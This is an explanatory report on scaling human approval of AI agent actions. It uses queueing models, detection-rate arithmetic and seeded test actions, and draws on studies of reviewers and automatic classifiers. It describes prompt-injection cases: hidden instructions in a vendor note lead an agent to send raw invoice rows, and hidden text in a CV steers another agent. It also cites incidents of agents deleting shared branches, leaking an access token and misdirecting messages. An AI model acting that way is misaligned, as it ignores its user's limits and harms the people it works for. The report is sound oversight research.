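# Scaling human approval of AI agent actions with queueing models and sampling inspection

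## What human approval of agent actions has to achieve

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. It can run commands, edit files, call other software over a network, send messages or pay bills. Human approval of agent actions means that the agent must stop before certain steps until a person allows or refuses them. This is hard to keep up because agents propose steps far faster than people can read them. Two older disciplines deal with the same mismatch. Queueing theory, which began with telephone exchanges, relates how fast work arrives to how many staff it needs and how long it waits. In sampling inspection, which began in factories, inspectors check a few items and use the results to judge the rest.

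An *action* is one step in which an agent changes something outside its own workspace, such as running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), making a payment or sending a message. An *approval gate* is a point where the agent stops until a person allows or refuses the action. *Escalation* means sending an action to that person instead of automatically allowing or blocking it.

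In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, two settings determine when an action needs human approval. The sandbox technically restricts where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy sets when the agent must ask, and the user can then approve that one action or every action of that type for the session. OpenAI's manual, *Auto-review*, lists actions that would wait for a person's approval: network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted folders, shell commands that need wider permissions, and a browser's first visit to a new website. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval during the run in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems it examined. It also notes that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts.

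### How much agents do, and how often they stop

The largest public count comes from *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), which collected the logs of GitHub's cloud coding agents on popular public projects from May 2025 to September 2026. It found 635,886 sessions and 28.5 million tool calls, a mean of 45.6 calls for each session with a log. A tool call is any single use of a tool, and many calls are not actions. About 40% viewed, searched or edited files, and another 37% were shell commands, some of which only read information. Sessions in which developers work alongside an agent on their own machines have more tool calls. Those in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) average about 110, or roughly nine for every instruction the developer typed.

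Only some of these calls reach a gate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of Codex inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 steps by Codex, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 crossed its boundary. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody, but OpenAI had a second AI agent review them instead. It refused seven, and in three of those cases Codex stopped to ask the user. These ratios depend on how restrictive a company makes its sandbox. At Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that some corporate customers used to have about 40% of actions blocked.

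For the person at the keyboard this adds up to "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which concerns that company's own coding agent. Users approve 97% of the prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer of mostly harmless actions would approve nearly all of them too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent lays before them, so they do push back when they stop to read. (A plan can of course be poor without being dangerous.)

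Many users turn off approval prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a computer can do. People also supervise less as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. One reason Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Since August 2026, Anthropic has been replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier by default. Designers now ration human attention and have to plan approval around how much is available.

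### The capacity limit

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writing about patent offices, courts and journals that face a flood of AI-written submissions, puts the limit in one line:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each item takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. For agent actions, L is the *service time*, which excludes the time an action waits for review. When V × L exceeds C, some items go unreviewed or each gets a shallower review. Even when V × L equals C, there is too little reviewer time in practice, because actions arrive unevenly and agents end up waiting. Queueing models describe these waits.

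An illustrative example gives these letters values. A company's agents take 20,000 actions in an eight-hour day, or 2,500 an hour. One in 1,000 is harmful, or 20 a day. The company has four reviewers, and each review takes 33.2 seconds. The *detection probability* d, the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful action when shown one, is 75.8%. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses, is 14.2%. The review time and both rates come from an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The review time is a median, used here in place of the mean.

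Reviewing all 20,000 actions at 33.2 seconds each would take 184 hours, or a full working day without breaks for 23 people. The four reviewers have 32 hours between them, enough for about 3,470 actions, or 17% of the total.

What gets past them follows in a few steps. Let p be the harmful share and let the reviewers see a share f of all actions, picked at random. Of V actions, Vp are harmful. Random picking is blind to harm, so the reviewers see the share f of the harmful actions as well, that is Vpf, and recognise Vpfd of them. The remainder is Vp − Vpfd. Dividing by V gives the *undetected harmful-action rate*, meaning harmful actions that nobody stops beforehand or finds afterwards, as a share of all actions:

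p(1 − f d)

Setting f = 1 and multiplying by V gives Naito's expression for undetected errors, Vp(1 − d). The derivation assumes that d does not change with the number of actions a reviewer has seen, and that an agent does not get a refused action approved by proposing it again in another form.

| Review, per day | Actions reviewed | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, let through | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
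| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Four reviewers, no pauses | 3,470 | 2.6 | 17.4 | about 490 |
| 23 reviewers, no pauses | 20,000 | 15.2 | 4.8 | about 2,840 |

Four people working at full capacity stop fewer than three harmful actions a day, and for each of those they refuse nearly 190 harmless ones. Even a team large enough to review every action would approve about five harmful ones a day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that having an overseer present does not make oversight reliable, and the formula shows how much the result depends on the detection rate d. If d were 13.6%, as in one trial that Anthropic commissioned, reviewing every action would still let through 17 of the 20 harmful ones. About as many get through when four reviewers check a 17% sample with d at 75.8%.

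Once reviewers are fully occupied, they can review only C/L actions and stop p × d × C/L harmful ones, however many actions the agents take. If the agents in the example took 40,000 actions a day, with the same harmful share, the four reviewers would still stop 2.6 harmful actions, but 37.4 would get through instead of 17.4.

Naito shows that if review work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the staff gives a team only 2.6 more years before work exceeds capacity. The model assumes steady compound growth, which agent use may not follow. On GitHub, sessions of the cloud agent climbed to about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 and then fell to about 840 by September. But the team in the example starts with six times as much review work as it can handle, so it is overloaded even without growth. It has to make f matter less by choosing which actions to review so that reviewers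 see a much larger share of the harmful ones than of the rest.

### Stopping harm and finding it later

The expression p(1 − f d) has the same value whether reviewers check an action before it runs or the next morning, because it measures only harmful actions that go undetected. But the damage can be very different. Approval before execution can prevent harm, while inspection afterwards can only find it, undo it where possible, and stop the agent from doing more.

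Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to restructure a live production database. An inspector who found these a day later could restore the branches only if someone had kept a copy. The inspector could cancel the token, but not undo anything already done with it. Restoring the database from the previous day's backup would lose the work done since.

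Recovery is also difficult when the agent itself has made an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, using a language model to annotate each one. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared much later. Resetting the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after a reset. Resetting the agent also doesn't reverse what it has already done to outside systems.

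Speed therefore matters a great deal in later inspection. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents reviews an interaction within 30 minutes after it ends. In that time, the agents in the running example take another 1,250 actions. If a single fault is causing the harm, some of those actions will repeat it.

Checking a random sample of actions removes very little harm directly, but it can reveal a problem among the actions nobody checked. Suppose the company lets its agents run and checks 500 of the day's 20,000 actions at random. On average, the sample contains half a harmful action, and the reviewers find 0.4. Now suppose a faulty update makes one action in 50 harmful, or 400 that day. The sample will contain about ten of these, and the reviewers will recognise seven or eight. The chance that they recognise none is about 1 in 2,000. They will have caught only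 about eight of the 400, but they will know that the 19,500 unchecked actions probably include many more harmful ones, and can hold those actions back, check them all, reverse them or shut the agent down.

The sample is therefore useful for deciding what to do about the rest of the actions. In factory inspection, a set of items that the inspector accepts or rejects as a whole based on a sample is called a *lot*. The inspector may reject a good lot or accept a bad one, and sampling plans specify the probability of each error, called producer's risk and consumer's risk respectively. Reviewers also make mistakes on individual actions. In a sample of 500, they would wrongly flag about 70 harmless actions whether or not anything was amiss, so someone has to confirm each finding before the team counts it.

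This works only while the rest of the lot can still be corrected, as with payments queued until evening or code changes waiting to be merged. If the lot consists of messages that customers have already read, rejecting it is a reason to apologise and change the agent, but the messages can't be corrected.

### Choosing what to count

A harm rate of "one in 1,000" is meaningless without a unit. The activity in *AgentLogs* can be counted as 28.5 million tool calls, 635,886 sessions or 317,878 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or decline). At one in 1,000, that would be 28,500 harmful calls, 636 harmful sessions or 318 harmful pull requests. A rate per call also differs from the rate per session. If one call in 1,000 were harmful, independently of the others, about 4.5% of sessions of average length would contain at least one harmful call.

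Even the smallest unit of agent activity needs a definition. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) divides a coding session into requests and each request into steps, where a step is one run of the model plus any tool calls it produces. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of shell commands as one action, so an agent cannot hide a deletion behind a harmless command. Harm usually depends on what the agent changes in the outside world. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent was told to get some information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. The run contained 98 agent steps over 22 minutes, but a reviewer would have seen the harm from the only two changes made outside the agent, the renamed account and the misdirected message.

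Smaller units of review are quick to check and easy to block individually. Larger ones carry more context but take longer to read, and they reach the reviewer after much has already happened. A company can reasonably approve single actions beforehand and sample whole sessions afterwards, as long as it doesn't compare the two rates as though they measured the same thing.

Harms also differ in size. In its study of real sessions, Anthropic rated actions from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action within the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking its entire source code, scores 10. This scale combines severity with reversibility. When planning review, it is better to record them separately, because reversibility determines whether inspecting an action afterwards is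 useful. In Anthropic's earlier sample of 998,481 tool calls, which its model Claude classified, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that share held in the running example, 160 actions a day would be irreversible, and one reviewer could check them all before execution in an hour and a half. The true share is probably higher there, because tool calls include many reads and searches that the example doesn't count as actions. Even so, an hour and a half is far more manageable than the 184 hours needed to review everything.

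The bound, meaning the amount of undetected harm the company will tolerate, can take several forms. A rate is easy to compare across teams, but it allows more harm as volume grows. At 5 in 10,000, the example's agents may take ten undetected harmful actions a day, and twenty if their volume doubles. A daily count stays fixed whatever the volume. Naito favours absolute numbers where single failures are grave, because failures increase whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

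A weighted bound limits total damage, counting worse errors more heavily. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assigns 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that should have gone to a person, and 1 for stopping a safe one. If two of the example's 20 daily harmful actions belonged to the 50-point class and the other 18 to the 5-point class, those two would account for 100 of the 190 points. Such weights deserve suspicion because they can determine which policy scores best. With Turan's weights, the lowest-scoring policy on a set of hard cases was to escalate almost everything, and Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would have changed that result.

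The escape formula gives a quick check on whether review can meet the bound, whichever form the bound takes. If b is the permitted rate, reviewers must see a share f = (1 − b/p)/d of all actions. To get from 20 harmful actions a day down to 10, the company would need random review of 66% of all actions, which would occupy 15 people for the full working day. No number of reviewers could meet a bound of 1 in 10,000, because f would have to exceed 1. To meet it, the company would have to build agents that do less harm, improve its reviewers' detection, or add a second check.

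### Harm that no single action shows

In the cases so far, the harm lay in a single action, and a reviewer could in principle recognise it by looking at that action. Hossain and colleagues describe a case where this is not enough. An agent has the job of reconciling invoices from suppliers, and its user has told it that the outside auditor should receive just the totals. The agent reads a vendor note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and nothing in the file name shows that the file contains raw rows. But sending it would break the user's instruction to share only summary totals.

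They call a violation *local* when the proposed call and its details are enough to reveal it, as with a payment to a barred recipient, and *cumulative* when a reviewer can see it only by relating the call to earlier events. If a prompt shows only the next step, even an attentive reviewer has to guess whether there is a cumulative violation. The reviewer needs the user's original restriction and the history of the file, and reading those takes time, so raising d also raises L and reduces the number of reviews. Later inspection can miss cumulative violations for the same reason. An inspector who draws single calls at random from a log will see the email to the auditor and approve it, so the sample has to include the relevant history with each call or consist of whole sessions.

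### Disagreement about what is risky

Both p and d presuppose that somebody can tell which actions are harmful. Turan tested this assumption on 125 actions of coding agents, a set weighted towards hard cases. The raters were three AI personas, created by instructing a language model to judge as a cautious, a pragmatic or a strictly rule-abiding reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, about halfway between the level expected by chance (0) and unanimity (1). The cautious and rule-abiding personas agreed fairly well (0.71 on the corresponding measure for pairs), while the pragmatic one agreed less with each of them (0.42 and 0.47).

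The personas were instructed to differ, so 0.52 does not estimate how much human reviewers would disagree, and agreement on everyday actions would presumably be higher. The exercise does show how much tolerance for risk can affect a label when the facts stay the same. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, leaving 38 for the gate, while the cautious persona called 45 safe, leaving 80. If a company used pragmatic raters in March and cautious ones in June, its measured share of harmful actions could double without any change in its agents. Before it starts measuring, a company needs a written definition of harm, with worked cases and a named person to settle disputes.

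## Measuring how long reviewers take and what they miss

Once a company has a written definition of harm, it can measure its reviewers' service time, detection probability d and false-alarm rate. It needs these three numbers before it designs anything else.

Values borrowed from other studies are a poor substitute for a team's own measurements. The running example takes its d of 75.8% from one experiment, while Anthropic's trial found 13.6%, so a team that picked the wrong figure would misjudge its reviewers by a factor of more than five. All three numbers also depend on how many prompts a reviewer has already answered, how fast new ones arrive and how rarely one is harmful, so the team should record those conditions along with the results.

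### Service time and false alarms

To measure service time, the team should start the clock when a reviewer opens a request, not when the agent makes it, because the request can wait for hours in between. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. The median time from a pull request's creation to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier part of each person's record to 13.5 hours in the later part. Yu and colleagues suspect that the wait grew because backlogs grew or because reviewers left routine agent work until last. Most of this time must be waiting, not reading, so a team that used such figures as service times would hire far too many people.

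Capacity depends on the mean service time, which a few long reviews can pull well above the median. Five reviews of 15, 25, 33, 42 and 110 seconds have a median of 33 seconds and a mean of 45. The 33.2 seconds in the running example is a median, so the capacity calculated from it is probably too high. If the mean were 45 seconds, the four reviewers could check 2,560 actions a day instead of 3,470. The team should also record individual review times, because waits in a queue depend on how much those times vary.

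The false-alarm rate is the easiest of the three to estimate. When harm is rare, the share of all actions that reviewers refuse is very close to the false-alarm rate, because nearly every action is harmless. In the running example, reviewers would refuse 14.3% of what they see, and the false-alarm rate is 14.2%. Someone still has to go through the refusals and remove the correct ones. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission prompts, so by the same reasoning they can't be rejecting much more than 3% of the harmless ones.

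A low false-alarm rate is not enough, because a reviewer who approved everything would have a rate of zero. The team also needs d, which it can't calculate from ordinary logs because they record which actions people approved but not which of those were harmful. To measure d, somebody has to give reviewers requests known to be harmful and count how many they refuse.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

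Anthropic did this on a large scale in a trial it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

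The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110.

Those counts matter for any plan to have a person check whatever the classifier lets through. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, about 5%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Six is a small number, but it suggests that people tend to miss the same commands the classifier misses, and that a team should measure d separately for the actions its reviewers will receive.

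Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Still, a reviewer in the running example reaches the fiftieth action after 28 minutes and has more than 800 left that day.

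The trial has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have approved actions more freely than people whose own databases were at risk. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that the product would become the default. The article doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate or decision times, so the 13.6% can't be used in a capacity calculation without figures from elsewhere. The result is strong evidence that people can approve obviously dangerous actions in the middle of other work, but weaker evidence about staff whose only job is to review.

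Evidence from normal use supports the same conclusion, since users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than permission prompts. Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The two groups may have differed in other ways, though, because users had to opt in to the classifier at the time.

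### More evidence takes more time

Part of the problem is what the prompt shows. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers, 20 on each of four interfaces, to approve or refuse 12 requests each, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | d | Harmless requests approved | False-alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
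| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 45.0% | 91.7% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details of the call | 43.3% | 56.7% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 67.5% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The facts in that log, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 75.8% | 85.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The last two interfaces contain identical information, and rearranging it may have made no difference. After adjustment, reviewers with the rearranged facts approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For the much larger drop from 55.0% to 24.2%, treating every decision as independent gives an interval of 19 to 43 points. The true interval is wider because each person made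 several of the decisions, but it probably excludes zero.

An overloaded team may stop more harmful actions with the short prompt than with the fuller one, because reviewers can check about twice as many actions. At 16.3 seconds per action with the short prompt, the example's four reviewers could check about 7,070 randomly chosen actions a day and stop 3.2 harmful ones. At 33.2 seconds with the fuller prompt, they would check 3,470 and stop 2.6. They would also refuse about 590 harmless actions with the short prompt, compared with 490 with the fuller one. The fuller prompt is the better choice when the team has time for everything it needs to review. If a person reviews the 160 irreversible actions a day, they would stop 45% of the harmful ones with the short prompt and 76% with the fuller one, which would take about 45 minutes more.

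Even the fuller interface failed in some cases. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either the log or the rearranged facts. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media who made a dozen decisions in about 20 minutes. They had no time to tire, and on average half the requests they saw were harmful. Professional reviewers who see at most one harmful request a day will probably detect a smaller share.

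### Habituation or earned trust

*Habituation* means that people respond less over time to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Yu and colleagues looked for it in 11,429 reviews. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on individual lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in a person's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. About half the reviewers approved more often over time, while 28% approved less often.

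The same figures would appear if the reviewers had learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers have less to complain about in changes they approve, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as carefully as before.

Smaller changes don't explain the rise, since the median size of the pull requests stayed about the same. Reviewers weren't becoming lenient in general either, since approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. But earned trust in agents and habituation to them would both produce that pattern, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality to distinguish the two. A company can distinguish them by planting test cases of constant difficulty. If approvals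 rise while d holds steady, the reviewers have probably learned which requests are safe, but if d falls as well, they have stopped looking closely.

People can trust an agent too much from the first day. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had already compromised. Each participant did three ordinary tasks, such as ranking job candidates with an agent that obeyed hidden text in a CV. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. With one general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something, compared with 20% with a reminder beside every reply and 25% when an alert interrupted the work at the suspicious output. The researchers reported that 2.7% correctly identified an attack.

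These percentages are not values of d, because nobody had to approve or refuse an action. There were also no uncompromised agents for comparison, so some of those who noticed "something" may have been guessing. It is also unclear how many people saw each warning, because the paper gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The more useful finding for designing a gate is that an alert helps most when the reviewer can verify the problem quickly. The interrupting alert raised noticing from 6.3% to 40% when people could check a cover letter at a glance, but only from 7.9% to 15% when they had to check travel options. Technical knowledge did not help either. Under the weakest warning, 6.8% of the technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others.

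### Why people miss rare harm

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, even when those things are no harder to recognise. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images for targets. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Harm in the running example is ten times rarer than that. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

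Radiologists also missed more cancers when cancers were rare, according to *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). The researchers added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the routine work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread these cases over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The service's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers, and none reported recognising an added case. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%.

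The clinic and the laboratory differed in ways other than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues argue that those differences should have helped in the clinic, where the radiologists believed they were looking at real patients. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so image quality can't explain those seven misses.

When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how they find fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms and answer "nothing there" sooner. A review team can therefore appear to be improving, with shorter service times and fewer complaints about wrongly refused actions, while d falls.

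Hossain and colleagues did not vary how common harm was, so any correction to their 75.8% is guesswork. If rarity multiplied the miss rate by 2.5, as in the mammography experiment, the miss rate would rise from 24.2% to about 60% and d would be 40%. If rarity instead multiplied the odds of a miss by the same factor as in that experiment (about 3.1), d would be 50%. At 50%, a team that reviewed all 20,000 actions would let through ten harmful ones a day instead of five. Just meeting the bound of ten a day would therefore require reviewing every action, with 23 people instead of 15.

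### Long watches and fast streams

Performance can also fall during a single shift. In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers noticed fewer submarines the longer they had been on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in steps and made a double step about 12 times in half an hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour test, according to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. This decline is called the *vigilance decrement*. In many later experiments it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

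An approval prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it, whereas the double step on Mackworth's clock was gone in a moment. A reviewer who looks away from a prompt causes a delay but doesn't necessarily miss anything. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial may therefore be due more to habituation than to failing attention, and the low-prevalence effect occurs even without a time limit.

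The findings about pace carry over more easily. The same chapter reports that people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when events come faster, even when the share of events that are signals stays the same. Speeding up the prompts may therefore lower d, so the extra reviews would help less than the formula p(1 − f d) predicts.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about how to explain this decline. In the terms of signal detection theory, one explanation is that people lose *sensitivity*, the ability to tell signals from everything else. Another is that they raise their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they want before reporting a signal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes early evidence for both and adds a third explanation, that people stop looking for a while. A review team can partly distinguish these explanations using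 its own data. If d and the false-alarm rate fall together, its reviewers have probably become more reluctant to refuse, or are no longer reading. If d falls while false alarms hold steady or rise, they have become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, perhaps because the pace is too high.

Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the task and feedback on performance each reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures for people who oversee agents, including rotation and training to recognise fatigue. None of this research tested people who approve agent actions, so a team should measure d before and after it introduces any of these remedies.

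### Seeded test actions

A *seeded test action* is an action that looks harmful but does nothing, which the team places in the ordinary review stream. The share that reviewers refuse is an estimate of d under real working conditions. Evans and colleagues suggested using this method routinely in hospitals. Airports already use a version of it, in which screening systems project stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reacts.

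Each seed needs an agreed label under the company's definition of harm, and the software must never execute it, whatever the reviewer answers. The team also needs a private register of seeds so that nobody counts one as a real incident. It helps to add harmless test actions made in the same way, as Evans and colleagues did with their 50 normal mammograms. If reviewers also refuse the harmless ones unusually often, something about the seeds is arousing suspicion.

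**How many.** For a margin of m on either side of the estimate, at 95% confidence, the team needs roughly

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m²

seeds. With d near 76%, that means 70 seeds for a margin of ten percentage points and 280 for five. Comparisons need more. For an 80% chance of noticing that d has dropped from 76% to 60% between two periods, the team needs about 130 seeds in each.

Adding too many seeds at once would make harm look common and raise the detection rate they are meant to measure. The example's four reviewers see 3,470 actions a day, including three or four harmful ones. Adding 50 seeds in one day would raise the share of harmful-looking actions from 0.1% to 1.5%. Spreading them over ten working days, at five a day, would raise it to only 0.24% and take less than three minutes of review time a day.

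For each seed, the team should choose the reviewer and the time at random, and record how many actions that person had already reviewed and how long the queue was. Random placement would put only about three of the 50 seeds among a reviewer's first 50 actions of the day. To compare fresh reviewers with tired ones, the team has to place extra seeds early and weight the results by the number of real actions in each part of the day. Each seed should be new to the reviewers, because they will warn one another about any that are reused.

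**How to compute the interval.** Suppose the reviewers refuse 38 of the 50 seeds. The estimate of d is 38/50 = 0.76, close to the value the example has used so far. A suitable 95% confidence interval is Wilson's, where k is the number caught, n the number of seeds, d̂ = k/n and z = 1.96:

[d̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( d̂(1 − d̂)/n + z²/(4n²) )] / (1 + z²/n)

The divisor is 1 + 3.84/50 = 1.077. The middle of the interval is (0.76 + 0.038)/1.077 = 0.741, and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.00365 + 0.00038)/1.077 = 0.116. So d lies between about 63% and 86%. The more familiar formula, d̂ ± z √(d̂(1 − d̂)/n), fails when d̂ is near 0 or 1. For 50 catches out of 50, it gives 100% with no margin of error, while Wilson's interval goes down to 93%.

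To hold undetected harm to ten actions a day, the company would need 13 people reviewing 58% of all actions if d were 86%, or 18 people reviewing 80% if d were 63%. A cautious planner would assume 63% or use more seeds to narrow the interval. The interval assumes that the 50 answers are independent, so it is too narrow if one reviewer makes most of the mistakes or if many seeds are variations on one idea.

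Fifty seeds give little information about individual reviewers. Each of the four will have seen 12 or 13, and someone who caught 9 of 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 47% to 91%. Many airports send screeners who fall below a set hit rate for remedial training, but airports have far more data on each person, so a review team should be slow to copy them.

### When seeds mislead

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that reviewers treat seeds differently from real harm. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of the images with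 loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of projected threats on average, and they may have caught some of them by noticing that the image was fake.

If 17 of the 50 seeds (34%) looked artificial and the reviewers caught all of them for that reason, they would have caught 21 of the 33 realistic ones, and the true d would be 64% rather than the measured 76%. In agent logs, the giveaway might be a folder that doesn't exist on the company's servers, a recipient nobody has heard of, or a dangerous command with no history leading up to it. Seeds adapted from the company's own past incidents avoid much of this problem. After each measuring period, the team can also ask reviewers which requests they took for tests.

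The mix of seeds also affects the estimate of d. With the best interface Hossain and colleagues tested, participants refused 82.5% of the local violations but 72.5% of the cumulative ones. Local violations are much easier to write, but a team that seeded only those would overestimate d for the rest. The team should estimate d separately for each kind and weight the results by how often each occurs in its incident records.

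Seeds can also change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a known T into 250 ordinary ones, and gave feedback after each extra one, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. When the target could be a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays had contained it. Eye tracking indicated that the students looked more readily at items resembling the target they had been seeing often, but didn't examine more items.

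Seeding may therefore help a company improve detection as well as measure it, but the evidence from more realistic tasks is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

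Becker and colleagues' result also means that reviewers who often see seeded database deletions may get better at catching deletions but not leaked credentials. The measured d would then be too high for every kind of harm the team hadn't thought to seed. To check for this, the team can leave one kind of harm out of the regular seeds, plant it only occasionally and without feedback, and compare its detection rate with that of the regular seeds.

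## Sizing the review team with queueing models

Once a company has measured the service time, it can calculate how long its agents will wait at the approval gate, which the capacity limit V × L ≤ C does not show.

### From arrival rate to waiting time

A queueing model of the gate starts from three numbers: the request arrival rate λ, the mean service time S, and the number of reviewers s. The *offered load*, a = λS, is the average number of reviewers the work keeps busy, measured in erlangs. The *utilisation*, ρ = a/s, is the offered load divided by the number of reviewers.

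In the running example, a reviewer who takes 33.2 seconds per action can handle 108.4 an hour, so the four reviewers can handle 433.7. If the company escalates 15% of its 2,500 hourly actions, 375 requests arrive each hour. The offered load is 3.46 and utilisation is 86%.

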